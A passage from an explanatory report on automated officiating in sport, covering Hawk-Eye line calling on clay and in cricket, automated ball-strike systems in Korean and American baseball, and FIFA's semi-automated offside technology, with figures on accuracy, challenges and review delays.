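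These limits suggest that the bell curve above overstates how often Hawk-Eye makes large errors. With a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, about 2.7% of errors would exceed 10 mm, and a system would break the limit in roughly three out of four 50-bounce tests. A system that passes reliably must have an average error below 3.6 mm or make fewer large errors than a bell curve predicts.

Checks at tournaments are less strict. The review official adds together the average error in millimetres, the number of errors above 10 mm and the number of wrong calls outside the 5 mm tolerance, divides the total by the square root of the number of shots, and multiplies by ten. A score below 10 passes. After 30 shots, a system with an average error of 3.6 mm and one error above 10 mm scores 8.4. With two such errors, it scores 10.2 and must be tested on more shots at a fourth location.

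A line-calling system must pass separate tests for clay, consisting of an accuracy test and at least two days of match play on the surface, before officials may use it for reviews there. To make live calls on clay, it must then go through an audit of matches from two red-clay events, a trial in which it runs in the background while officials use it only for reviews, and a live tournament with line judges as back-up. ITF's *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems* lists four systems that have qualified for live calls on clay, including Hawk-Eye.

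That is evidence that the technology works on clay, but it doesn't guarantee good performance in Paris. The ELC Authorisation Body warns that its results apply to the places and conditions it tested, and strongly recommends that organisers check a system at their own venue. To answer the question Mauresmo could not, the FFT could run a system in the background at Roland-Garros and use high-speed film to settle the cases where its call differed from the umpire's reading of a mark.

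### Collins and Evans against Hawk-Eye

Collins and Evans objected to replays that look like a record of exactly what happened, but they did not want sports to abandon ball tracking. In Sports Video Group's *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (2008), Collins called Hawk-Eye "a great idea and a great machine". He and Evans argued that viewers who see a crisp picture of a ball touching a line by 1 mm will overestimate how well technology can resolve disagreements between people.

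Collins and Evans proposed that broadcasters show the likely error, for example as a circle around the ball or as a percentage. A commentator could then say that a call was 90% certain. The proposal was consistent with Hawk-Eye's design, since the patent application describes a decision that depends on whether the probability of the ball hitting its target is above a threshold. Collins and Evans wanted the company to publish both the probability and the threshold.

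Cardiff University's *We can be serious* (2008) also makes a more radical proposal, the "Automated Decision Principle", under which machines should correct random errors but reproduce systematic ones. Random errors include those an official makes when a player blocks the view, while systematic errors are those most people make in the same direction. Under this principle, if a skidding ball looks out to everyone, the machine should call it out even if its measurements suggest that the ball just touched the line.

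This principle is hard to accept in tennis. The 2007 Wimbledon study mentioned earlier found that officials tended to call good balls out, and adopting it would turn that bias into a rule. The principle makes more sense in cricket, where umpires have deliberately given the batter the benefit of the doubt. No player in a tennis rally has a similar claim to protection, and under Rule 12 a ball that touches the line is good, however it looks.

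Hawk-Eye Innovations, the manufacturer, criticised the paper. The researchers responded with an open letter to the company's founder, Paul Hawkins, and Hawkins replied, according to Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*. Hawkins had already defended the technology in interviews with the website Cricinfo about its use in cricket. He said the system had located the point of impact to within about 5 mm in tests on thousands of deliveries from a bowling machine, even though the camera footage stopped two metres earlier. The error could reach 20 mm if the ball had travelled only a short way after bouncing, and the company withheld the replay when it had too little footage of the flight. Hawkins also argued that it didn't matter why a ball had moved unexpectedly, since the system tracked what the ball did.

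Hawkins gave typical accuracy and a rough upper limit, which is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the system is guesswork. It does not answer the complaint about replays, because viewers still saw a single path with no indication of whether it came from good or poor data. The system's owners accept that it is not infallible, according to CICES, a surveyors' institution.

### Umpire's call in cricket

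Cricket has since built the uncertainty into its rules. A batter can be out "leg before wicket" (lbw) if the ball hits their leg and would otherwise have hit the wicket, the three stumps behind them. The leg interrupts the ball's path, so the system has to predict the rest of it. When a team asks for a review, the tracking overrides the umpire if it shows the ball missing the wicket or hitting it with more than half of its width. If the ball would only have clipped the wicket, the umpire's decision stands, whether it was out or not out, under a rule known as "umpire's call".

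The zone of doubt is wide. A cricket ball is about 72 mm across, so half a ball is 36 mm, well above the 5 to 20 mm of error that Hawkins described. Two identical deliveries can produce opposite results if the umpires judged them differently, which many viewers find hard to accept. But the arrangement lets a review correct an obvious mistake without treating a faint predicted touch as certain. In 2012 Collins and Evans published a second paper, subtitled "why cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly".

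If tennis copied the rule and deferred to the line judge inside the zone of doubt, close calls would probably become less accurate. In 2008 Mather estimated a line judge's uncertainty at less than 40 mm. If 40 mm is treated as a standard deviation, a line judge would be right about a ball 2 mm out 52% of the time, or 54% if the standard deviation is half that. On the earlier assumptions, the machine would be right 67% of the time. Most tournaments also no longer have line judges to defer to.

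Clay is different because the ball leaves a mark that the umpire can inspect. A version of cricket's "umpire's call" rule on clay would give the final decision to someone with evidence that the cameras do not use.

### Consistency at the margin

For a ball within 2 or 3 mm of the line, consistency arguably matters more than a small gain in accuracy. Nobody on court can tell who is right at that distance, and small random errors should even out between players over a season. Players can reasonably expect that the decision won't depend on the score, the crowd or who hit the ball. Electronic calling does well by that standard. The Ruud call did less well if a spectator's shout prompted the umpire to check the mark.

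Consistency is not enough when the errors are larger or all go the same way. If the clay at one end of the court has worn down by a millimetre, a system could misplace every ball there by 3 or 4 mm. The errors would affect both players alike, since they change ends, but the system would keep getting close calls wrong.

Another question is whether players can accept a decision they believe they can see is wrong. Collins argued in a 2010 paper on the philosophy of umpiring that justice in sport is different from accuracy and is best served by restrained use of technology. Roland-Garros offers a version of this justice, because a player who loses a point can look at the same evidence as the umpire.

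The overrule that players reportedly want would combine the two approaches. Marks on clay tend to spread, so a mark that touches the line is weak evidence that the ball was in and should not overturn an electronic "out". A complete mark with clear space between it and the line is much better evidence that the ball was out, provided the umpire has found the right mark.

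## Baseball: full automation in Korea, appeals to the machine in the United States

When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the plate umpire, who stands behind the catcher, decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate. The pitch leaves no mark there, unlike a tennis ball landing on clay. A pitch that passed through the zone is a strike, and one that missed it is a "ball". Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

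Two baseball leagues use tracking cameras to call balls and strikes, but in different ways. The Korea Baseball Organization (KBO) has let the automated ball-strike system (ABS) call every pitch since 2024. Major League Baseball (MLB) tried full automation in its minor leagues but gave it up. Since 2026, it has let players appeal umpires' ball-strike calls to ABS.

### Korea's decision

The presidents of the KBO's ten clubs voted to fully automate ball and strike calls at a board meeting in October 2023, according to The Korea Times' *KBO to adopt robot umpire, pitch clock in 2024*. The league had tested the automated ball-strike system (ABS) in the Futures League, its minor league, since 2020. It said ABS had become precise and consistent, that umpires now received the calls faster, and that the change would "ensure fair play for pitchers and hitters alike". The board also adopted a pitch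 clock to help shorten games, which averaged 3 hours and 12 minutes.

Before ABS, teams often protested pitch calls to the plate umpire, and the arguments delayed games and annoyed fans, according to Starnews (2026). Under full automation, teams have nobody to argue with, because the umpire only repeats a call heard through an earpiece.

Teams cannot appeal the machine's call, but they can question whether the umpire announced it correctly. The league gave each club an earpiece in April 2024, after umpires concealed a call that one of them had missed. Under the procedure described in The Korea Times' *KBO gives clubs in-ear devices* (2024), a team official may ask for confirmation if the umpire's announcement differs from what the club heard. The official must ask before the next pitch, or within 20 seconds if the pitch ended the inning. The league also told the ABS official at each game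 to step in when the umpire's call differs from the machine's.

### Why MLB gave up full automation

MLB began its trials in 2019 in a partner league, where a machine also called every pitch and the umpire heard the call through an earpiece. By 2023 ABS was in every ballpark in Triple-A, the highest minor league. Triple-A tested both full automation and challenges until June 2024, when it switched permanently to challenges, according to theScore.

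Commissioner Rob Manfred said in May 2024 that the league had originally assumed everyone would think, "If you can get it right every single time, that's a great idea." Players told the league that full automation could harm the game in other ways, and those who had used ABS strongly preferred challenges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots calling balls and strikes in MLB?* (2024).

MLB polled Triple-A players and field staff that summer (Michigan Public, *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026*, 2025). *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with MLB executives and fans, also gives the results for fans.

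| Preferred arrangement | Triple-A players and staff | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| ABS calls every pitch | 8% | 23% |
| Umpire calls, with challenges | 54% | 47% |
| Umpire calls, without ABS | 38% | 30% |

Most people in both groups wanted ABS in some form, but more wanted no ABS at all than wanted it to call every pitch. The players' answers are especially informative because Triple-A had tried both versions.

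Much of the players' resistance concerned framing, a catcher's skill at making a borderline pitch look like a strike by moving slightly while receiving it. These movements don't affect calls made by tracking cameras, so full automation would make the skill worthless and could end some catchers' careers. Manfred said players considered framing part of the "art of the game", according to TribLive.

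Framing succeeds when an umpire calls a strike on a pitch that missed the zone, so a league that protects the skill also protects some mistakes. Accuracy alone would hardly justify this, but players evidently regarded winning a borderline call as part of the contest between the two teams. Under the challenge system, a batter can sometimes undo good framing by appealing, but framing still affects every pitch that nobody challenges.

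Umpires seem to have preferred full automation to the challenge system. Ibarra (2025), in *Rob Manfred*, quotes the commissioner saying they were more receptive to ABS on every pitch, because nobody would then know how they would have called it. Manfred said a challenge exposes an umpire's mistake to a stadium of 48,000 people.

MLB's Joint Competition Committee approved challenges by nine votes to two on 23 September 2025. *MLB Competition Committee Approves Automated Ball-Strike System For 2026 Season* (Adams, 2025) reports that all six owners and three of the four players voted in favour, while one player and the only umpire voted against. The vote is weaker evidence of consent than the poll, since the owners could have passed the plan alone. Manfred nevertheless told reporters that his "single biggest concern" was introducing the system in a way players could accept, according to CBS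 Sports' *Rob Manfred says MLB will propose automated ball-strike challenge system*.

MLB (2025) announced the rules along with the decision. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the machine's call matches the umpire's. A team with none left gets one more in each extra inning. The batter, pitcher or catcher must request the challenge immediately by tapping his head, without help from anyone else. The scoreboard then shows an animation of the pitch, and the whole process takes about 15 seconds. Manfred argued that this system corrected mistakes at important moments while preserving the umpire's "integral role" and the rhythm of the game. John Stanton, who chaired the committee, added that fans would enjoy the challenges.

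### Turning the strike zone into numbers

The rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional space above the plate, measured when the batter is ready to swing, from just below the kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. Umpires never applied that definition exactly, and the rules made their judgement final. A machine needs exact boundaries, so both leagues had to choose them.

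MLB first programmed a three-dimensional strike zone. Players found it uncomfortable, particularly on curveballs, which can drop sharply enough to clip only part of the zone. The rulebook makes such a pitch a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. One umpire told the league that if he called it a strike, "the dugouts are going to go crazy". MLB replaced the three-dimensional zone with a flat rectangle at the front of the plate, then moved it back to the middle, where fewer of these curveballs pass through it. The league was adjusting the machine to match human umpires as well as using it to correct them.

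The top and bottom of the strike zone were harder to set. In 2023 MLB tried to base them on each batter's stance, but the tracking had no measuring point between the hip and the shoulder. The league went back to using standing height, which is easier to measure and does not change when a batter crouches. Over the years it tried setting the top at between 51% and 56% of the batter's height, partly in the hope of getting more balls hit into play. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts but increased walks. Wang and colleagues report that the league settled on a zone slightly smaller than the one its umpires had been calling.

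MLB now sets the top of the strike zone at 53.5% of the batter's height and the bottom at 27%, and makes the zone as wide as the plate, 17 inches (43.2 cm). For a batter 180 cm tall, the top is 96.3 cm above the ground and the bottom is 48.6 cm. If any part of the ball touches this rectangle, the pitch is a strike. A baseball is a little over 7 cm across, so if its centre is 99 cm high, its bottom is at about 95 cm and the pitch still counts.

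The KBO chose different numbers. In 2024 it put the top at 56.35% of height and the bottom at 27.64%, and added 2 cm on each side of the plate, according to Yoo (2024), in *KBO touts accuracy of automated ball-strike system following tests*. For 2025 the league lowered the zone to between 55.75% and 27.04% without changing its size, as *KBO establishes pitch clock expands ABS strike zone for 2025 season* reported. The same 180 cm batter would have these zones:

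| | MLB, 2026 | KBO, 2024 | KBO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 96.3 cm | 101.4 cm | 100.4 cm |
| Bottom | 48.6 cm | 49.8 cm | 48.7 cm |
| Width | 43.2 cm | 47.2 cm | 47.2 cm |

The Korean rectangle is about 18% larger than the American one. A pitch that crosses the middle of the plate with its lowest point 96.5 cm high would be a ball in MLB and a strike in the KBO, and each call would be correct under that league's definition. Tennis has no equivalent, because the lines are in the same place for every player and both players can see them. In baseball, a call is "accurate" if it agrees with the definition the league chose, which can favour pitchers or batters.

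The shape of the strike zone matters too. A club official told Kim (2026), in *'If the players hadn't been pushed this far,' KBO's lack of communication*, that Korean umpires called something close to an oval before automation. A rectangle adds four corners where batters had rarely had to hit the ball. The official said rounding them off would be technically easy and that people in the game had suggested it before 2024, but the league never discussed it. MLB's zone also has corners, but they matter only when a player challenges a call.

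### Korea's results and the argument over stadiums

According to the KBO, ABS had missed 21 of the 55,026 pitches thrown in 185 games by 8 May 2024, or about one every nine games. Yoo does not say whether the system failed to track these pitches or called them wrongly. If the figure covers only tracking failures, it shows that ABS nearly always made a call, but not how often the call was right.

Teams were already complaining that the zone differed from one stadium to another. The league responded by testing the system at all nine of its ballparks in April 2024. A pitching machine fired balls at a memory-foam board with the strike zone drawn on it, and officials compared the dents with the system's calls. The average error was 4.5 mm horizontally and 4.4 mm vertically. The worst stadium averages were 5.8 mm horizontally, at Gocheok Sky Dome, and 6.7 mm vertically, at Jamsil. The KBO concluded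 that the system's calls were consistent across the league.

These errors are small, but the published averages do not settle the complaint because they leave out direction. If one stadium's system places every pitch 5 mm too far left and another's places every pitch 5 mm too far right, both have an average error of 5 mm, but their zones are 1 cm apart. One round of tests also cannot show whether a stadium's zone moves from day to day, as players were still alleging in 2026.

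The club official who spoke to Kim said that at some stadiums the system's readings shifted between series, or even daily. Clubs compare the readings with those from their own tracking equipment, and this official's club treats its TrackMan readings as the true location. But a disagreement between two systems does not show which is wrong. The official also called Gocheok the most accurate stadium, whereas the league's test had found the largest horizontal error there. Repeating the foam-board test on several days at each stadium and publishing the direction of the errors would give the players a better answer.

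The NC Dinos' captain, Park Min-woo, blamed old cameras and pointed to MLB's superior Hawk-Eye equipment. The published figures do not show a large gap. League officials in the United States have given Hawk-Eye's median error as 0.17 inches, or 4.3 mm, and said they were 99% confident that an error would be within 0.48 inches, or 12 mm. The Korean test produced similar averages, although the two leagues measured error in different ways. (Manfred once told an interviewer that the tracking was good to a hundredth of an inch, which is 17 times better than his own officials' median.)

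Park Min-woo had a stronger complaint about secrecy. He said he had learned only in the third season of ABS that the league adds 3 cm to every batter's height to allow for spikes. At the 2025 percentages, that would raise the top of the zone by 1.7 cm and the bottom by 0.8 cm, more than the typical tracking error in the league's test. Batters also dig their feet in, which lowers them. The addition may be reasonable, but players who did not know about it could not object to it.

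Even so, he did not want to go back to human calls. "I'm not saying not to use it," he told reporters, and called ABS a very good system that treated both teams equally. Oh Ji-hwan of the LG Twins doubted that it was fair from one stadium to another and said it made him hesitate at the plate, but he accepted that it was staying.

Fans appear happier than players. In the KBO's survey on the 2025 season, 94.6% knew about ABS and 81% thought the league's rule changes had a positive effect, according to Park (2026), in *'Machines Don't Lie' ABS awareness overwhelming 94.6%*. The 81% also covers the pitch clock, so it isn't an approval rating for ABS alone. There is also some support for the hope that ABS would shorten games. *The impact of the automated ball strike system ABS on baseball* used data from 2021 to 2023 to predict how long games in 2024 would have been without ABS, and found that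 actual games were shorter. The difference includes the effect of anything else that changed in 2024.

### Why a 54% success rate is not an error rate

In MLB's first regular season with challenges, players made 10,557 of them, or 4.35 per game. The machine overturned 5,686 calls, a success rate of 54% (Associated Press, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, 2026). Players mostly challenge calls they already doubt, so, as in tennis, this rate doesn't measure how often officials are wrong overall.

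Suppose an umpire calls 150 pitches in a game, roughly the average, and gets 94% of them right. That leaves nine mistakes. If players make four challenges and win two, their success rate is 50%, but the umpire's error rate is 6%, and seven wrong calls still stand. The 94% is realistic, since the website Umpire Scorecards put individual umpires' accuracy in 2025 between 91% and 96%, although it used a different strike zone. Close pitches are harder to call. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) found that in 2026 umpires miscalled about 20% of four-seam fastballs (the most common pitch in its sample) within three inches of the ABS zone's edge.

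The success rate also depends on who challenges. Catchers won 59% of their challenges and pitchers 40%, though both challenge pitches that the umpire has called balls. Catchers have a better view of the pitch. If MLB had barred pitchers from challenging, the overall success rate would have risen without any change in the umpiring.

How often players challenge also depends on the situation in the game. In Triple-A in 2024, players challenged more than 8% of pitches when the batter had three balls and two strikes, but only 1.6% of first pitches, according to Michigan Public (2025). A call at three balls and two strikes can end the batter's turn, so a player may reasonably risk a challenge even when unsure the call was wrong. Earlier in the turn, it can make sense to accept a call that is probably wrong.

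Players sometimes save a challenge when they should have used it. *Challenge or Pass?* (Lee et al., 2026) describes a first-inning pitch to Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals, when the team had two runners on base and both challenges left. The umpire called a third strike, which ended the inning. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the strike zone, but Marte did not challenge. Lee and colleagues found that players let many such calls go unchallenged over the season.

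Based on the season's figures, challenges corrected about 2.3 calls per game. That is a modest improvement if an umpire makes nine mistakes a game, though players can aim their challenges at the mistakes that matter most. The benefit also varied by team. Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, estimates that challenges gained the Cincinnati Reds a net 16.8 runs over the season and lost the Cleveland Guardians a net 13.4. When a machine calls every pitch, no team can lose runs because its players misjudge when to appeal.

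Tracking error also affects challenges, since a pitch that the system shows missing the zone by 1 or 2 mm may have touched it. MLB's animation persuades viewers in the way Collins and Evans warned about in tennis. Fans told Wang and colleagues that it was a reason to trust the system, and one put the system's accuracy at 99%.

### Whether MLB will automate every call

In 2024, Manfred left open the possibility of full automation when he said challenges should be the form of ABS in the major leagues "at least as a starting point", according to MLB's *Commissioner*. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025), a law journal article, predicts that legal sports betting, demands for fairness and better technology will push the league from challenges to full automation, despite resistance from players and the need to negotiate with unions. MLB does not appear to have announced any such plan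 as of early December 2026.

The technical obstacles to full automation are small, because every major-league ballpark already has the cameras and the machine's call is already final when a player challenges. The US Open tennis tournament was in the same position from 2018, and three years later it had no line judges on any court. But tennis players had no skill like framing to protect, and many were glad to stop challenging. Baseball players seem to enjoy challenging. At the All-Star Game in July 2026, the Toronto pitcher Dylan Cease called challenges "entertaining", and most of the players there agreed, according to KTOP-AM's *MLB stars praise ABS for more than just accuracy* (2026).

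## Football: automated measurement of offside with a human decision

FIFA, football's world governing body, and the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game, use cameras and sensors to establish whether a ball crossed the goal line or an attacker was ahead of the defence. A human still decides whether that attacker affected play. "I know that someone called it 'robot offside'; it's not," said Pierluigi Collina, chairman of FIFA's referees committee, when FIFA (2022) announced its offside system for that year's World Cup. He said referees and their assistants were "still responsible" for the decision.

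### Goal-line technology

A goal counts only if the whole ball has crossed the line between the posts. This is purely a question of fact, but for a long time football's authorities refused to use technology to decide it. In March 2010 IFAB ended its experiments with goal-line technology. That June, England were losing 2–1 to Germany at the World Cup when Frank Lampard's shot hit the underside of the crossbar and bounced down well behind the line. The referee and his assistant missed it, and Germany won 4–1. As with Serena Williams's backhand in 2004, television viewers saw the mistake almost at once. FIFA's president, Sepp Blatter, apologised to England and reopened the question of whether to use goal-line technology.

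IFAB approved goal-line technology in July 2012. FIFA first used it at the Club World Cup that December and at a World Cup in 2014. When the ball crosses the line, the system sends a signal to the referee's watch within about a second, so play doesn't have to stop for a review.

Nobody checks the goal-line system's signal before the referee receives it. The referee still formally awards the goal, but from 20 or 30 metres away rarely has a better view than the cameras. The system can fail, as it did in an English match in 2020, but its task is simple because the goal line, unlike the offside line, does not move with the defenders.

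### How semi-automated offside worked in 2022

Attackers are in an offside position if, when a team-mate plays the ball, any part of their head, body or feet is in the opponents' half and nearer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. Arms do not count. The last opponent is usually the goalkeeper, so the second-last is normally the deepest outfield defender.

An official therefore has to know exactly when the pass was made and where both players were at that moment. Research at the University of Bath found that people judge the kick to happen an average of 132 milliseconds later than it does, according to heise online's *EURO 2024*. An attacker sprinting at 8 metres per second covers more than a metre in that time.

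Video assistant referees (VARs) can reduce this error by stepping through the footage. Before semi-automated offside, the VAR and a replay operator chose the frame that showed the kick, then placed crosshairs on the attacker and the defender to draw the lines. The system that FIFA used at the 2022 World Cup automated most of this work:

1. Twelve cameras under the stadium roof tracked the ball and up to 29 points on each player's body, 50 times per second.
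2. A motion sensor inside the ball sent out data 500 times per second, which the software used to find the "kick point", the moment when a player touched the ball.
3. The software calculated the offside line from the positions of the players' limbs. If an attacker who had been offside at the kick point then received the ball, it alerted the video officials.
4. The video officials checked the proposed kick point and line by hand before informing the referee.
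5. After the officials had confirmed the decision, the software turned the same data into an animation for the stadium screens and television.

Johannes Holzmüller, who runs FIFA's technology programme, said the human check in the fourth step was the reason for calling the system "semi-automated".

The ball sensor can also detect touches that people miss. In July 2026 Croatia thought they had equalised against Portugal in the 103rd minute of a World Cup match. The sensor showed that Igor Matanović's head had touched the ball on its way to Mario Pašalić, who was offside at that moment, so the goal did not count. B.T.'s *Chip i bolden hjalp VAR med at annullere kroatisk udligning* (2026) noted that the touch was hard to see with the naked eye.

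### Why FIFA began alerting assistant referees

In the 2022 system, only the video officials received the alert. The assistant referee, who watches for offside from the touchline, still had to judge by eye and often had to wait before raising the flag. Video review had created this delay. Officials can use review to cancel a goal scored after a missed offside, but if an assistant wrongly stops an attack, they can't find out how it would have ended. Officiating guidelines therefore told assistants to let an attack finish when the offside call was close.

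Delaying the flag exposed players to injury in attacks that should already have ended. In May 2025 the Nottingham Forest striker Taiwo Awoniyi hit a goalpost during one such attack, suffered an abdominal injury and spent time in an induced coma. The assistant referee had followed the guidelines, according to TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026). One accident doesn't show how often delayed flags lead to injuries, but the delay had no benefit when the attacker was clearly offside.

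For the 2026 World Cup, FIFA sent alerts for clear offsides straight to the officials on the pitch. FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026) gives quicker decisions and a lower risk of injury as the reasons. The assistant referee hears a sound when a player is more than 10 cm offside. The Daily Observer's *FIFA introduces advanced offside technology for 2026 World Cup* (2026) reports that the threshold was 50 cm in earlier trials at the Club World Cup and the Intercontinental Cup. It also reports that assistant referees keep the final say on when to flag and may leave the flag down if they suspect a technical fault.

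The threshold gives the system a margin for error. Suppose an attacker runs towards the goal at 8 metres per second while a defender steps away from it at 2 metres per second. The distance between them changes by 1 cm every millisecond, so the software would have to mistime the kick by 10 milliseconds to make a level attacker look 10 cm offside. With the old 50 cm threshold, the error would have to be 50 milliseconds.

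The ball sensor takes a reading every 2 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2 cm in this example. The 2022 cameras recorded a frame only every 20 milliseconds, which corresponds to 20 cm. A 10 cm threshold is therefore reasonable if the sensor identifies the right touch and the software estimates the players' positions between frames, but it would be risky if the software used the nearest camera frame instead.

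FIFA also scanned all 1,248 players at the tournament to make three-dimensional models of their bodies. The models should help because an offside can depend on the edge of a shoulder or the tip of a boot, and 29 tracking points give only a rough outline of a body.

### How much time it saves

Collina told reporters in February 2022 that "being fast and being accurate don't work together," according to Jamaica Observer's *Fifa backs semi-automated offside system to boost VAR* (2022). Semi-automated offside was supposed to improve both speed and accuracy. According to heise online, a decision took 70 seconds on average with the older method, and sometimes five minutes. It expected the new system to take 15 to 25 seconds, with the images ready within five. On those figures, the human check would take up most of the remaining time.

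The best direct comparison comes from the first two rounds of the 2022–23 Champions League, where VAR teams using the system reached decisions 52 seconds faster on average than teams without it in the Europa League (Champions Journal's *On the right lines*). The sample was small, and the two competitions may have produced different kinds of incident. UEFA, which runs both competitions, also owns Champions Journal.

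The Premier League, England's top division, introduced its own version in April 2025, with up to 30 cameras per stadium and no ball sensor. The league's *Semi-automated offside technology* predicted that the system would save about 30 seconds on close calls but not improve accuracy, because reviewers had found every offside call that season correct. The league also quoted Tony Scholes, its chief football officer, as claiming "100 per cent accuracy on factual offsides" after video review. This appears to mean only that reviewers found no mistakes. It cannot show that the hand-drawn lines were right to the centimetre, because the reviewers had no independent ground truth, like the high-speed film that testers use in tennis.

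The league's figures for total delays do not show a clear benefit either. The Premier League had already cut the average VAR delay per match before the system arrived. The Refsplaining article *Should we set time limits on VAR checks?* attributes the fall over the whole of 2024–25 to better training and small time savings on individual checks, as well as the new technology. Thairath Online reported a longer average delay for 2025–26.

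| Premier League season | Average VAR delay per match | Semi-automated offside |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 64 seconds | No |
| 2024–25, first 11 rounds | 36 seconds | No |
| 2024–25, whole season | 39 seconds | From April 2025 |
| 2025–26 | 48 seconds | Yes |

These averages include checks for fouls, handballs and red cards, so the rise in 2025–26 does not show that offside checks became slower, only that any time saved on them was too small to keep the overall average falling. Supporters have not noticed much improvement. Gaydio's *Three quarters of fans oppose use of VAR in Premier League* reports that fewer than 3% of nearly 8,000 fans surveyed thought decisions came within a reasonable time. Just over half of them attended more than 15 home games a season, so the sample may not represent people who watch on television.

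### Failures in measurement and display

In January 2026, an offside check in a cup semi-final between Newcastle and Manchester City took more than five minutes because too many players were in the penalty area for the automated system to work. Officials went back to drawing lines by hand and disallowed City's goal. RTÉ's *Delay in ruling out Manchester City goal against Newcastle* (2026) reported that the automated system would have made the check much quicker.

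The Premier League had warned of such "edge cases", in which players block the cameras' view of the ball or of each other. These cases are likely at corners and free kicks, when many players crowd the goal and officials also have a poor view. The fallback, in which officials draw the lines themselves, worked but was slow, and they can use it only if they still know how.

At the World Cup, a display fault caused more trouble than any known measurement fault. Switzerland won an early penalty against Qatar after an attack that looked offside to many viewers, but no animation was displayed to show otherwise. FIFA blamed "a brief technical outage" and said it had not affected the VAR's work, according to FourFourTwo's *FIFA statement confirms cause of 'distrustful' VAR error in Switzerland vs Qatar* (2026). Before that statement, the former England defender Gary Neville said on ITV, "It is offside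 in my eyes until they prove to me different" (The Daily Star's *'A brief technical outage'* (2026)).

Neville expected more from the animation than it can provide, because it only redraws the data behind the decision, as Hawk-Eye's replays do in tennis. But it does let viewers check that the officials considered the right players and the right pass, and without it viewers had to take FIFA's word for that.

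### Why interference resists automation

The referee penalises a player in an offside position only if the player becomes involved in play, for example by playing the ball, blocking the goalkeeper's view or challenging an opponent for the ball. Clearly trying to play a ball that is close also counts if the attempt affects an opponent, even if the player never touches the ball.

A player's position can be measured at a single instant, but interference depends on what happens next and on what the opponent would otherwise have done. Cameras can record a defender stepping to the left, but not whether the defender would have stayed put without the offside attacker there. The defender's own account is not neutral, because the defender has a stake in the decision.

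In the Manchester derby of September 2026, Erling Haaland scored the only goal for Manchester City, but the on-field officials ruled it out for offside. The semi-automated system showed that he was 3 cm onside, so the VAR recommended awarding the goal. However, his team-mate Enzo Fernandez, who was offside, had tried to head the ball just before it reached Haaland. The Manchester United defender Lisandro Martinez said of Fernandez, "I went to him because he was in front of me", and added that this had left Haaland free.

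During the match, the league explained that Fernandez "didn't play the ball". Milton-Bell (2026) pointed out in *Refereeing decisions steal the spotlight in contentious Manchester derby* that this was true but did not settle the matter, because a player can be offside without touching the ball. Howard Webb, the head of refereeing at Pro Ref, which manages the league's officials, later said the goal should not have stood. According to *EPL* (Babalola, 2026), he said the VAR had become "super-focused" on Haaland and developed "tunnel vision". The VAR should have sent the referee, Michael Oliver, to watch the incident on a pitchside screen.

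The measurement of Haaland's position may well have been correct, but the decision was wrong. Its precision may have drawn attention away from the harder question about another player, although a VAR drawing lines by hand could have made the same mistake.

Experienced officials and clubs also disagree about what counts as interference. In November 2025 Liverpool had a Virgil van Dijk goal disallowed against Manchester City because officials thought Andrew Robertson, who was offside, had made "an obvious action directly in front of the goalkeeper". Liverpool argued that the incident met none of the law's criteria. Kildare Nationalist's *Howard Webb says 'not unreasonable' for Liverpool goal at City* (2025) reported that Webb called the decision "not unreasonable". Software trained on past decisions could learn to predict officials' rulings in such cases, but those rulings would still be judgements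 rather than measurable facts.

FIFA's 2026 system automates some of the evidence by building a three-dimensional version of the match from the tracking data. The VAR can use it to check whether an offside player stood between the goalkeeper and the ball, but still has to decide whether the obstruction was serious enough to penalise.

Changing the definition of an offside position would not remove this problem. Arsène Wenger, FIFA's head of football development, has proposed a "daylight" rule under which attackers would be onside if any part of their body were level with the defender. Ingenia's *Football by numbers* (2026) notes that there would still be a point at which a player goes from onside to offside. Officials would still have to judge whether a player beyond that point had interfered.

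### Does the official still decide?

After the assistant hears an offside alert, officials must still decide whether the player interfered. At the World Cup, Alex Freeman scored for the United States against Australia, but the assistant had flagged for offside. FOX Sports' *How Referee Improvements Are Helping World Cup Matches 'Flow Better'* (2026) attributed the flag to an alert about Freeman's team-mate Folarin Balogun, who was in an offside position near the goalkeeper. After a review of about two minutes, the VAR decided that Balogun had not blocked the goalkeeper's view, and the goal stood. Australia's assistant coach, Paul Okon, thought that Balogun had probably impeded the goalkeeper (The Nightly's *Fans left bewildered by VAR call which gave USA 2-0 lead* (2026)).

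By FOX Sports' account, the alert was correct about Balogun's offside position, and the mistake was to treat that position as an offence. FOX Sports nevertheless called the flag a faulty decision that came from the technology. Madison365 reported that the American players were already celebrating when they noticed the flag, so the review could restore the goal. If the referee had stopped play before Freeman's header, there would have been no goal to restore. Faster alerts protect players from needless collisions but give assistants less time to judge interference before they flag.

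Officials have much less reason to disagree with the system on position alone. An assistant can't see whether an attacker is 12 cm offside or level, particularly while also watching for a pass 30 metres away. The assistant could reasonably ignore an alert if every attacker was obviously two metres onside, or if the ball had come from an opponent. Such cases are signs of a fault, and FIFA reportedly allows the flag to stay down when there is one. Tribune.ie's *Revolutionary offside technology set to transform the 2026 World Cup experience* reports that Micheal Barwegan, an assistant referee who has worked with the system, considers it at least as accurate as an assistant on ordinary offsides, though not perfect.

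The absence of an alert is less informative than an alert. The player may be onside, offside by 10 cm or less, or offside by a metre while the system is not working. The last case would be a silent failure, like a missed "out" call in tennis, but it is less dangerous in football because the assistant referee still watches the line and the VAR checks every goal.

The VAR has better grounds than the assistant referee for disagreeing with the system. The Premier League requires the VAR to confirm that the system has found the right kick point, players and body parts. Replays can show that the software measured from an arm, which does not count, or missed a touch. But in a case like Haaland's, a VAR cannot tell 3 cm onside from 3 cm offside by eye. Redrawing the line by hand would not help much, since typical broadcast cameras record at half the frame rate of the automated system's fastest cameras.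 Research also suggests that people who confirm machine outputs may check less carefully once they expect the outputs to be right.

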